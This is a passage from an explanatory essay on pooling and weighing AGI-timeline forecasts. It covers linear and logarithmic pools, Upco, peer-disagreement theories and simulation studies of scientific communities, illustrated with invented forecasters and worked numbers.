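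Ana can get 29% in either order if she updates the weights along with the forecasts, using the same rule that turns a track record into weights. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order without this step, but only because its weights stay fixed, so it ignores evidence from the quiet years about who is the better forecaster. With quantile averaging, the order changes the answer slightly, and there is no built-in way to give more weight to the better forecaster.

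The linear pool has a different kind of consistency, in that its probability for any event depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that event. Ana can therefore combine two timelines one date at a time. The logarithmic pool doesn't allow this. Combining Nora's and Omar's whole timelines gives a 12% chance of AGI within two years, but combining their odds on that one question gives 10.5%. Anyone who reports a logarithmic pool should say whether they combined whole timelines or only the odds on one question.

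Even the linear pool can give two answers if Ana divides the question into two steps, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and then of AGI. Averaging Ana's and Ben's overall forecasts gives 27.5%. Averaging their forecasts for each step and multiplying the two averages gives only 25%, because this method doesn't account for the fact that Ana thinks both steps are more likely than Ben does. If the researcher did arrive in time, that would be some evidence for Ana's view, so the chance of AGI following should rise from 42.5%, the average of her 75% and his 10%, to 47%.

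Easwaran and colleagues consider a similar effect a flaw in averaging. Suppose one person thinks each of two coins has a one in three chance of heads, another thinks two in three, and both consider the tosses independent. If they average their probabilities for each possible pair of results, heads on the first coin raises the averaged probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. But this is reasonable if they are unsure which of them understands coins better, since heads on the first coin is evidence for the person who thought heads more likely.

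### When agreement should raise confidence

If two people both say 60%, every kind of average gives 60%, even though their agreement may itself be evidence. In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dosage is right, and an equally qualified colleague who works it out separately is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but the colleague's answer should raise it, because two careful people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

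Easwaran and colleagues recommend multiplying the odds in such cases. They call their rule Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". If the two credences are p and q, both people should adopt

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1. Multiplying them gives more than 750 to 1, so both doctors should be about 99.9% confident. By the same calculation, two friends who each give a 60% chance that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both raise their confidence to 69%.

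In this simple form, the rule works badly for timelines because it treats a 50% forecast as a sign that the forecaster has no evidence. If Ana gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 50% chance and Ben gives it 5%, then under the rule both should say 5%. But Ana probably started much lower and rose to 50% because of evidence she found.

The remedy is to divide by the odds that both of them would have given before they saw any evidence the other lacks:

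combined odds = Ana's odds × Ben's odds / shared starting odds

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability, from Ana's 50% and Ben's 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 50% |

In the last row, Ben's forecast matches the starting point, so he has no private evidence to contribute and they both adopt Ana's 50%. Tammet and colleagues note that leaving out this correction counts the starting point twice.

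The correction can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose Ana and Ben both say 30%, which the uncorrected rule lowers to 16%. If each rose from 20% to 30% after finding separate evidence that AGI is closer, they should now rise to 42%. If they both made that move after reading the same report, they should stay at 30%.

Two forecasters' evidence is separate enough for the corrected rule if three conditions hold. First, they can agree on a starting probability given the evidence they share. Second, each then learned something from a source the other didn't use, and an error in one source wouldn't make an error in the other more likely. Third, each reports a well-calibrated credence that doesn't already include the other's opinion. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule can then in effect add the other forecaster's evidence to your own, at least for opinions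 about objective chances.

Ana and Ben might meet these conditions if she had tested an unreleased model and he had collected data on how much AI speeds up laboratory work. Two people who both rely on METR's report don't meet them. Dietrich and List similarly recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and multiplying when everyone's information is private apart from a common background. Most forecasters are in between, and Dietrich and List say such cases need more complicated rules.

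Easwaran and colleagues suggest a rough adjustment that reduces each person's influence. If five people's opinions are worth three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5, used as an exponent. Suppose ten people start at 20% and all move to 30%. If their evidence were independent, Ana should conclude that AGI is 98% likely. If the ten opinions are worth only two independent ones, each gets a weight of 1/5 and the answer is 42%. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles correlated opinions properly.

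Ana also has to decide which question to apply the rule to. Suppose she and Ben agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if AI research strongly accelerates itself, and 10% if it doesn't. Each has found separate evidence and gives strong acceleration a 70% chance, so each gives AGI a 45% chance. If they started at 50% on acceleration and apply the rule to that question, they move to 84% on acceleration and 52% on AGI. If they apply the simple rule directly to AGI, they fall to 40%, even though their evidence agrees. Easwaran and colleagues recommend applying the rule to the underlying hypothesis when people's evidence is about that hypothesis. The forecast for AGI then never exceeds 60%, however many people agree about acceleration.

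### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his two reasons is that very smart, well-informed people still disagree after years of debate, and they draw on fields that no individual can fully judge. To justify a narrow range of dates, you would have to think your epistemic peers are unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, but this "actually happens half the time".

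Ord's second reason is that many of these people have broad timelines themselves. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord also compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the three curves had similar shapes and overlapped substantially. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three, known as a linear pool, would be a reasonable forecast. With equal weights, using this pool is like picking one of the three experts at random and then drawing a date from that expert's timeline. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80%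 interval from three to 100 years away.

The latest date in Nora's own 80% interval is 13 times as far away as the earliest. In the linear pool, it is 27 times as far away. Howerton and colleagues split the variance of a linear pool into the average of the forecasters' own variances and the variance of their means. For Nora and Omar, these are 1 and 0.59 on the log scale, so 63% of the pool's variance comes from their own uncertainty and 37% from their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that the two parts were about equal for LEAP's expert panel.

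Disagreement alone can also produce a broad timeline, but only under some methods. Suppose Nora and Omar keep their medians of three and 14 years but become much more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. The linear pool's 80% interval is still wide, from 2.4 to 17 years. The logarithmic pool's interval is only 4.7 to 8.9 years, and neither forecaster gives that period more than an 8% chance. Peerhood determines how Ana should weight the two forecasts. It broadens her timeline only if she also thinks either forecast could be right as it stands, which is the assumption behind the linear pool.

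Ord's first reason doesn't depend on the weights being exactly equal, though. When Nora gets three times Omar's weight, the latest date in the interval is still about 22 times as far away as the earliest. Ana needs to give her rivals a substantial chance of being right, but it doesn't have to be half.

The second reason has weakened for people with short timelines since Ord wrote, because the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues put more probability on the next few years than Kokotajlo had earlier in the year. But Erdil still expected full automation much later, so experts continued to disagree.

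Broad timelines also don't settle how urgently to prepare, which is the most practical question. Nora's and Omar's timelines are equally broad in proportion to their medians, but she gives AGI within two years a 34% chance and he gives it 3%. Someone making that decision has to choose between these numbers or combine them. Broad timelines don't correct an error that all the forecasters share, either.

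Instead of combining the two numbers, Ana could keep the range of 3 to 34%. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024) discusses this approach, which uses imprecise probabilities. It avoids a precision she may not have, but it leaves unclear whether she should take a precaution that is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI within two years is above 10%.

### Common errors

- Averaging medians and calling the result the median of the linear pool. For Nora and Omar, this makes AGI seem two years further away.
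- Pooling forecasts of different events, or conditional forecasts with unconditional ones. The result isn't a forecast of anything in particular.
- Adding people to an average one at a time. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone with a credence of 30% ends at 60% if they average with a peer at 50% and then with one at 80%. In the reverse order, they end at 52.5%. Averaging all three at once gives 53.3%.
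- Leaving out people who have no median to average because they think AGI may never arrive. This makes the combined date too early. The linear pool can include them, because they still have a probability for every year.
- Pooling forecasts that already include one another. Suppose two people at 60% talk, apply Upco and both move to 69%. If someone at 80% then multiplies in both new figures, the result is 95%, but the original figures support only 90%. Averaging is more forgiving: if Nora and Omar each moved a third of the way toward the other's probabilities, their equally weighted linear pool wouldn't change. But if both had moved toward Kokotajlo's, the pool would include his view without Ana having given him any weight.
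- Combining waits that start on different dates. If Nora said "three years" in 2025 and Omar says "14 years" now, Ana should convert both to calendar dates. She should also remove the probability Nora gave to dates that have since passed without AGI, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%.

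## Deciding when holding firm is justified

Every method of combining forecasts assumes that a forecaster should give her rival's view some weight. Defenders of the steadfast view think she may sometimes keep her own forecast unchanged, but they disagree about when.

Mara and Theo are two more invented forecasters. Mara gives a 55% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Theo gives 20%. They have read the same reports, have similar track records, and considered each other peers before they compared numbers. On the equal weight view, both should now say 37.5%.

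### Whoever read the evidence correctly

The case for each forecaster moving toward the other's forecast is that if Mara and Theo are equally able and equally well informed, neither seems to have a reason to favor their own. Kelly (2006) replies that this leaves out how well each of them weighed the evidence this time. Two equally good chess players don't always draw, and the winner of one game needn't think he is the better player. Mara can likewise believe that Theo misjudged the evidence this time and still count him as a peer.

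On this "right-reasons" view, whoever read the evidence correctly may keep their forecast. If the evidence supports Mara's 55%, she may keep that forecast and Theo should adopt it. The reverse holds if the evidence supports Theo's 20%.

Kelly also worries about double counting. An insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, it would have no reason to consider her age as well. Similarly, Mara can use Theo's forecast as a stand-in for evidence she hasn't seen, but once she has seen all his evidence, she may be counting it twice if she also counts his forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the insurer knows how the teenager drives, whereas Mara can't be sure she has understood the evidence, so Theo's forecast can still be a reason to think she has misunderstood it.

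Kelly also considers people who might have disagreed but don't. Suppose a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The arguments for that side would be as strong as before, so it seems odd to say the survivors should now be more confident. Kelly concludes that what matters is the strength of the arguments, not the number of people who accept them.

Justin answers that only an actual disagreement, not a merely possible one, is evidence of a mistake. Your friend at the restaurant could always have disagreed about the bill, so you learn nothing new from that possibility, but learning that she did disagree should roughly halve your confidence. This also explains the tyrant case. The victims had considered the arguments and disagreed, and their deaths don't remove that evidence.

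The right-reasons view gives Mara little practical help, because she and Theo each already thought they were following the evidence. If both apply it, neither will change their mind, and at least one of them will be making a mistake. Kelly accepts that it is often hard to tell who has read the evidence correctly. The view also applies only when both people have the same evidence. Kelly agrees that you should give considerable weight to someone whose opinion rests on evidence you lack, so an outsider can't use the view to dismiss a researcher who has tested an unreleased model.

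### Counting both the evidence and the disagreement

Kelly later took a more moderate position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). He imagines a mathematician who correctly recognizes that her proof of a conjecture is sound. She shows it to several colleagues, one at a time, and each independently decides that it is flawed. She would be unreasonable to remain practically certain, even though she is right. If the colleagues' combined judgments should make her less confident, the first colleague's judgment should already have made her slightly less confident.

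On this "total-evidence" view, both a peer's disagreement and the original evidence count. Suppose you and a peer share evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You read it correctly and say 0.2, while your peer overestimates its strength and says 0.8. The equal weight view requires you both to move to 0.5. Kelly objects that the evidence then makes no difference, since the same two opinions would lead to 0.5 whatever the evidence supported. On the total-evidence view, you should both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

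The equal weight view also seems to make it too easy to acquire a reasonable belief. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one person says 0.7 and the other 0.9. Both have made a bad mistake, yet under that view 0.8 becomes the reasonable credence for them once they meet.

A simple formula, not Kelly's, shows one way to combine the evidence with people's opinions. Suppose the correct reading of the evidence counts as much as eight people's opinions.

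| Evidence supports | People say | Equal weight | Evidence counted as eight opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 50 people say 0.2 and 50 say 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

In the last row, opinion almost completely outweighs the evidence. Kelly accepts this result when many peers have judged independently, but AI forecasters often haven't. The ten people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 provided only about two independent updates, so the evidence should count for more than the number of people suggests.

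Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, gives the best reply to Kelly. How far you should move toward a peer's view depends only on what your evidence supports. You may have read the original evidence correctly, but once a peer disagrees, nothing in your evidence shows that you are the one who did, and each of you thinks the other made a mistake. So having been right doesn't justify moving less.

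Kelly argues that someone who correctly sees what the evidence supports is better justified in trusting their reading of it than someone who gets it wrong. Cohen doubts that this advantage remains once the two disagree, and adds that it wouldn't help even if it did. You may have better grounds for trusting your thermometer than I have for trusting mine, but if you know nothing about my thermometer, you can't say yours is more accurate.

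Cohen is less sure what the person who misread the evidence should do. In the example, both the original evidence and your opinion support 0.2, so your mistaken peer should move all the way to 0.2, while you would have to move from that correct credence to 0.5. Cohen accepts that this may be right, because only you received misleading evidence from the disagreement. But Cohen also suggests that 0.5 could be defended for both, because people who know they usually reason well have some reason to trust their first answer, even when it is wrong.

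Cohen's argument is the better guide to what Mara should believe today, because she can't act on a difference she can't detect. But Kelly identifies a danger in compromise. If she and Theo both adopt 37.5% and stop there, they may never find the mistake that separated them. She can adopt 37.5% now and still review the evidence with him.

### High confidence and what you know about yourself

Some disagreements seem to call for almost no compromise. Justin adapts an example from Kelly in which an editor hears a colleague, who normally knows as much common history as she does, say that the Black Death never happened. She should obviously not become half convinced.

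Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, explains such cases by how confident you were justified in being and what you know about your own situation. For example, you may know that you are sober and paying attention without knowing the same about the other person. Lackey (2010) calls this kind of personal information a "symmetry breaker". When your belief was very well justified to begin with, a symmetry breaker can entitle you to conclude that the other person is the one who is mistaken.

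Holding firm on a forecast requires confidence in the probability itself. You can be very sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and if a friend said 20%, you would suspect they were joking. Mara would need to be similarly justified in thinking that 55% is the right probability.

No timeline forecast comes close to meeting that standard. Kokotajlo and Erdil have both shortened their timelines substantially, and Kokotajlo did so within three months. They had good reasons to change their minds, but a forecaster whose estimate may change that much within months can't treat a peer's different estimate as absurd.

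Some claims behind a forecast are much better justified than others. If Theo gave 20% because he believed that no AI had ever solved a famous open problem in mathematics, Mara could be sure he was wrong, since anyone can check the Navier–Stokes proof by computer. She could hold firm on that point and ask him to revise his forecast.

Her personal information doesn't help much either. Mara knows that she worked carefully and meant what she said, but Theo has published his reasons and answered her questions, so she has good evidence that he did too. Besong objects more broadly, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, that the most straightforward reading of Lackey's view would permit dogmatism. You always know more about your own state of mind than about anyone else's, so on that reading personal information would always break the tie in your favor when your confidence was high and justified.

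Justin makes a similar point with the pilot at risk of hypoxia. If her copilot warns her that the altitude may be impairing her reasoning, she can't use her certainty about the fuel to dismiss the warning, because that certainty came from the reasoning that may be impaired.

The philosopher David Enoch defends a related view. He argues that nobody can step outside their own perspective, so Mara has to start from what she believes. When Theo disagrees, she should lose confidence in her forecast and in both people's reliability, but more in Theo's than in her own. Justin objects that this counts the same disagreement twice. If Mara takes it as a sign that Theo made a mistake, she has already accounted for it and has no further reason to revise her forecast. If she takes it as a sign that she may have made the mistake, she can't also use it to lower her opinion of his reliability.

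### When the evidence allows more than one answer

Perhaps neither forecaster has made a mistake. According to permissivism, the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. Kelly describes two people, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one. Both credences are reasonable, and both people knew this before they met, so it seems strange that they should have to change their minds on meeting.

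Kelly thinks the equal weight view can avoid this problem only by accepting the uniqueness thesis, which holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. For Bayesians, who start with a prior probability and update it as evidence comes in, this means there is only one reasonable prior. Many Bayesians reject this, and some accept any set of priors that obeys the laws of probability.

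Priors matter a great deal in forecasts of unprecedented events. Suppose Mara started just below 20%, because she thought AI that can do research would probably speed up its own development. Theo started just below 5%, because dramatic predictions about technology rarely come true on time. Both then read the same evidence and agree that it multiplies the odds by five, so Mara ends at 55% and Theo at 20%. Neither misread the evidence, and they can't settle which prior was better by pointing to benchmarks they have both already taken into account.

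In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people can't go on disagreeing if they have the same priors, update correctly and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. As Kelly (2006) points out, assuming the same priors amounts to assuming that people already agree about what any piece of evidence would show. Mara and Theo don't, so the theorem can't show that either of them is irrational to keep disagreeing.

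Conciliationists answer that two credences can be equally reasonable without being equally accurate. Mara will have the better (lower) Brier score if the intelligence explosion happens, and Theo will if it doesn't. Cohen argues that because Mara has no reason to think her forecast is more accurate than Theo's, she has evidence that moving toward his would make hers more accurate. Justin agrees that conciliationism can allow several rational answers as long as there is a single most accurate one.

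Mara can object that by her own estimate, moving would make her less accurate.

| Probability used to calculate the expected score | If she says 55% | If she says 37.5% | If she says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's 55% | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.370 |
| An even chance that 55% or 20% is right | 0.265 | 0.234 | 0.265 |

In the first row, she does best by staying at 55%. But this calculation evaluates her disputed forecast using that same forecast, which violates the independence principle. If she treats both forecasts as equally likely to be the right probability, she does best at 37.5%. The dispute over permissivism is therefore partly about whether she may use her own forecast as the standard.

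Cohen goes further and argues that if Mara recognizes that 20% is as reasonable as her own 55%, she should move toward it even without meeting Theo. *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* makes the more modest point that a peer's disagreement gives you higher-order evidence even if uniqueness is false.

Permissivism also doesn't specify how much variation is reasonable. The two people in Kelly's example differ only slightly, while Mara and Theo are 35 points apart. Theo has still made a mistake if the evidence permits only estimates from 30% to 60%, and Mara has if it permits only estimates from 10% to 40%.

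She can at least find out whether priors explain the gap by asking Theo where he started and how much the evidence moved him. If both say the evidence multiplied their odds by about five, they should discuss their starting points. If she says twenty and he says two, one of them has probably misread something, and they should go through the evidence together. Permissivism gives her no reason in either case to think 55% is closer to the truth. It supports her claim to be rational, but someone planning for an intelligence explosion needs an accurate probability.

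### Disagreement about conciliationism

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, and many of them regard each other as peers. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, turns this into an argument:

1. If peers know that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it.
2. Peers know that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

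Dixon argues that this shows people who accept conciliationism can't justifiably believe it while the disagreement lasts, but grants that it doesn't show conciliationism is false. Dixon applies the same reasoning to every attempt to avoid this conclusion. A defense of conciliationism needs premises, and if peers dispute those premises, conciliationists should suspend belief in them too.

Dixon points out that other philosophers, including some conciliationists, reject Elga's argument for exempting conciliationism from its own advice, so by conciliationist standards the argument can't settle the matter. Tomas Bogardus claimed that people can simply see that the equal weight view is true, but many say they can't. Others hope that philosophers will eventually agree, but philosophers rarely reach consensus on important questions.

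Will Fleisher suggests that conciliationists could "endorse" their theory without believing it, as scientists pursue promising hypotheses before confirming them. But Lara Buchak and Elizabeth Jackson think you can keep believing a theory while lowering your credence in it, so peers also disagree about the right attitude to take. Dixon concludes that conciliationism will almost certainly always undermine itself and that people should abandon it.

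Justin replies that Dixon's argument depends on treating belief as all or nothing. People who work with credences can average them when they disagree, instead of suspending belief. Suppose eight philosophers give conciliationism a credence of 80% and two give it 10%. If they all move to the average, 66%, they can still think conciliationism is probably true.

This shows that conciliationism doesn't have to undermine itself, but the result depends on how opinion is divided. If five philosophers were at 80% and five at 10%, the average would be 45%. Dixon cites surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which philosophers were fairly evenly divided on many traditional problems, so this less favorable case is realistic. Justin concludes only that philosophers still disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change people's beliefs about the original question, but that if it should,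 conciliationism probably follows.

The steadfast view doesn't have this problem. Kelly found it unsettling that many respected philosophers disagreed with him about disagreement, but his theory implied that this was no reason to doubt it. That consistency is not much evidence for the theory, though, because a rule never to listen to anyone would be just as consistent.

Mara can decide how far to move without knowing whether conciliationism is true. Suppose she has 45% credence in conciliationism, which would move her forecast to 37.5%, and thinks she should otherwise stay at 55%. A rough compromise is 0.45 × 37.5% + 0.55 × 55%, or about 47%. Committed defenders of the steadfast view would reject this calculation, but it shows that she would need to be nearly certain that conciliationism is false to justify ignoring Theo.

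### What each view tells Mara and Theo to do

The table assumes that the evidence they share supports 20%, although neither of them can be sure of this.

| View | Mara, who said 55% | Theo, who said 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight view | Moves to 37.5% | Moves to 37.5% |
| Right-reasons view (early Kelly) | Moves to 20% | Stays at 20% |
| Total-evidence view (later Kelly) | Ends between 20% and 37.5% | Ends between 20% and 37.5% |
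| Cohen | Moves to 20%, or perhaps 37.5% | Moves to 37.5% |
| Lackey | Moves substantially, because her forecast isn't justified well enough to hold firm | Moves substantially, for the same reason |
| Permissivism | May stay at 55% if the evidence also permits it | May stay at 20% |
| Dixon | Can't rely on conciliationism as a reason to move | Can't rely on conciliationism as a reason to move |
| Justin | Moves to 37.5%, if averaging is the right way to compromise | Moves to 37.5%, on the same condition |

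If the evidence supported 55% instead, then on the right-reasons view Mara should stay at 55% and Theo should move to it. On the total-evidence view, both should end up between 37.5% and 55%.

The views differ less in practice than the table suggests, because Mara doesn't know which row describes her situation. If she wants to follow the right-reasons view but thinks the evidence is equally likely to support 55% or 20%, her best guess at the correct forecast is 37.5%, the same as on the equal weight view. Kelly could insist that Mara should believe whatever the evidence supports, but to do that she would first have to decide how much to trust her own reading of it.

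A number near the middle of the two estimates is therefore a sensible starting point for forecasters who really are peers. Mara should stay closer to 55% only if she has a reason that would also persuade someone who had not taken a side.

### Good and bad reasons to hold firm

The least controversial reason to hold firm is having evidence the other forecaster lacks. If Mara has tested a new model and Theo hasn't, even Cohen agrees that Theo should defer to her on what the tests showed. She should describe the results to him if she can, and ask what he has seen that she hasn't. If he sees everything she saw and stays at 20%, she no longer has this reason to hold firm.

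Mara also has good reason to hold firm if she can point to a mistake in Theo's reasoning. Suppose Theo started from a forecast of 40% and halved it to allow for a government slowdown, without noticing that the 40% already allowed for one. He can check this without accepting anything Mara believes about AI. Once he corrects it, his forecast is 40%, and the midpoint rises from 37.5% to 47.5%. The correction doesn't entitle her to ignore the remaining 15-point gap. She should also search her own reasoning just as hard, since almost anyone's forecast contains some mistake and she won't find hers if she checks only his.

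Mara can also give Theo less weight if he merely took his 20% from someone whose forecast she has already considered, such as Erdil. If she hasn't considered Erdil's forecast, learning that Theo took his number from it is a reason to do so.

A vivid story of how events will unfold is a poor reason to hold firm. Mara may describe how AI takes over coding, then research, then chip design, and each step may seem natural. But if the story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true. Her forecast can be higher than 33% because an explosion could also happen in other ways, but the story's detail is no reason to raise it. Theo may have an equally detailed story about power shortages and failed experiments.

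Confidence alone doesn't justify Mara in holding firm either. Kelly thinks good reasoning deserves more weight than bad, but concedes that the two can feel exactly the same to the person reasoning. If Theo is as sure of 20% as Mara is of 55%, confidence gives neither an advantage.

Agreement among friends can be just as misleading. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. He couldn't believe this was an accident. If Mara would probably have said 20% after five years among Theo's colleagues, her own colleagues' agreement on 55% is no reason for her to keep that estimate.

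## Reporting forecasts so that dissent stays useful

Suppose Mara and Theo both move to 37.5%, and everyone else in their field also compromises with their own peers. Each forecast has probably become more accurate. But a newcomer will hear similar numbers from everybody, and won't learn that some had found reasons for 55% and others for 20%. The forecasters may also stop looking into those reasons, since they no longer seem to disagree with each other.

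What Mara should believe is therefore a separate question from which mix of opinions and projects helps her field find the truth. She may be right to move her credence toward the views of people who disagree with her, even if the field needs people who keep working on unpopular ideas.

### Why a field needs people on unpopular ideas

According to the lecture *Communication and Diversity* (2014), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that diversity can raise a community's chance of success when two theories compete. Suppose ten researchers want to know what will hold back AI progress. They all think there is a 70% chance that it is computing power and a 30% chance that it is a lack of data from outside software. Anyone who studies the true cause has a 25% chance of finding decisive evidence, independently of the others.

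| Researchers on computing power | Researchers on data | Chance that someone finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 66% |
| 9 | 1 | 72% |
| 7 | 3 | 78% |

They do better by splitting up, because a tenth person on computing power adds little to what the other nine would find.

Ambition can push them part of the way. If all ten study computing power and only one can get the credit, each has about a 6.6% chance of it. If one of them switches to data while the other nine stay, that person has a 7.5% chance. After that, nobody else gains by moving, so ambition raises the group's chance of success to 72% but not to 78%.

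In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) describe a conflict between epistemologists, many of whom tell scientists to compromise with peers who disagree, and philosophers of science, who often defend scientists who hold firm. Joseph Priestley, for example, kept defending the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, despite strong evidence against it. Stubbornness like this can help a field by keeping alternatives alive. But the ten researchers in the example above didn't have to be stubborn, because they agreed on every probability and still chose different work.

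### When less communication helps

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) examines how widely scientists should share their results. It starts with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they prefer, so only the last two test the new one.

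The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests go slightly badly. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so the chance of two misleading results here is 16%. Once all four researchers have seen both results, their credences fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all go back to the old treatment and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would still have been 56%, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

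Zollman then simulated larger groups:

1. Each researcher starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
2. Researchers above 50% test the new treatment. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. All of them update on their own results and on those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. They repeat this until everyone uses the old treatment, or until everyone is more than 99.99% confident in the new one.

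In some groups the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbors' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck in a ring discourages only a few people and the rest keep testing. But they took much longer, since good news also spreads slowly in a ring.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round, so the better treatment produces one extra success on average, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 16. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, the ring's advantage in groups of ten fell below two percentage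 points, and at 52.5% it disappeared.

Larger groups and larger batches of data also shrank the advantage. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and rings 100%. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups.

Forecasting AGI could be one of these very hard problems, because few people collect original data and forecasters with very different timelines often predict similar benchmark scores for the next year. But nobody has measured whether the field fits the narrow conditions in which rings do better. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of later research, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple answer to whether more connections help a group form reliable beliefs.

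The original result also requires that researchers learn about a treatment only by choosing to test it. Much of the evidence about AI reaches forecasters whatever they believe. Companies will release new models and METR will test them even if Ben changes his mind about AGI. But somebody has to decide to collect data on, say, how much AI speeds up laboratory work. If everyone who doubts short timelines gave up both their doubts and their projects, people could stop collecting that kind of data.

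Keeping forecasters apart would help prevent them from abandoning a good idea too early, but each would see less of the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers keep exploring both options, or that they require more data before treating a question as settled. Either approach lets scientists guard against this problem while using all the available evidence.

### Changing your belief without changing your project

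*The Mix Matters* (Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, 2025) tests whether researchers can compromise on what they believe and still investigate different things. Its simulations add a step to Zollman's. After the researchers share data and update on it, they also share their credences, and those who compromise move to the group's average.

The team combined different responses to disagreement with three rules for choosing what to test. Under the first rule, researchers always tested the option they thought better. Under the second, they tested that option 99.5% of the time and the other 0.5%. Under the third, they switched only after the other option had looked better for ten rounds. Groups had 3 to 12 members, and everyone saw everyone's data. The team ran each combination 1,000 times.

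When researchers always tested their favorite option, groups that compromised did significantly worse than groups that held firm. Averaging their views gave everyone the same favorite, so one misleading batch of data could end all testing of the better option. When researchers explored 0.5% of the time, the two kinds of group did equally well.

Waiting ten rounds before switching helped both the groups that compromised and the groups that held firm, but those that held firm still did better. With a wait of 50 rounds, the gap was small. Groups of ten that compromised found the better option 93.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for those that held firm.

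So compromise did the most harm when people immediately dropped any project they no longer thought most promising. A field can avoid much of that harm by keeping some people on less popular projects, whatever they believe. The evidence comes only from a simulation, though, which used Zollman's success rates of 50% and 50.1%. On easier problems, compromise might do little harm under any of the rules.

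### A long project and a shorter forecast

Suppose Ben wants to spend six years studying how businesses adopt AI, and the study will be useful only if he finishes before AGI arrives. He gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and Ana gives it 70%, so their average is 40%. May he accept the 40% estimate and still start the study?

He may still choose the study if it is valuable enough. Suppose it is worth 10 units if he finishes in time and nothing otherwise, while a series of short projects would be worth 5 units whenever AGI arrives. The study's expected value is 9 by his original forecast and 6 by the average forecast, both more than 5. Toby Ord, who argues for broad timelines, similarly treats a one in five chance that a book will come too late as reducing its expected value by only a fifth.

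If the short projects were worth 7, the average forecast would favor them. Ben could then justify his study only if it benefited the field in a way the calculation left out. For example, if thirty colleagues already do short projects and nobody else studies adoption, one more short project may add much less than 7.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people should focus on short timelines. One of his reasons is that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes sooner. This is a good argument against half the field working on six-year studies, but it still leaves room for a few such studies.

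Ben may find it hard to work for years on a project that he thinks has a 40% chance of coming too late. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, suspects that many people can't devote their lives to an idea they expect to fail, and that pioneering researchers may need to be overconfident. Lewis regards this overconfidence as a drawback that the community should limit. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, argues for his own economic theories without it. He sees himself as a "worker ant" who nudges the profession toward the truth, but thinks that anyone with the power to set policy should follow the consensus.

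Sumner's distinction matters when other people bear the risk. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologists Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke publicly disagreed about how deadly the virus was and how much strict measures would help. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest the disagreement may have helped science by encouraging different lines of research. But they cite studies finding that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden, where Giesecke was an adviser. Ben can study whatever he likes, but if a government asks him whether to prepare for AGI by 2029, he should give the probability he believes after taking Ana's view into account.

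### Two numbers instead of one

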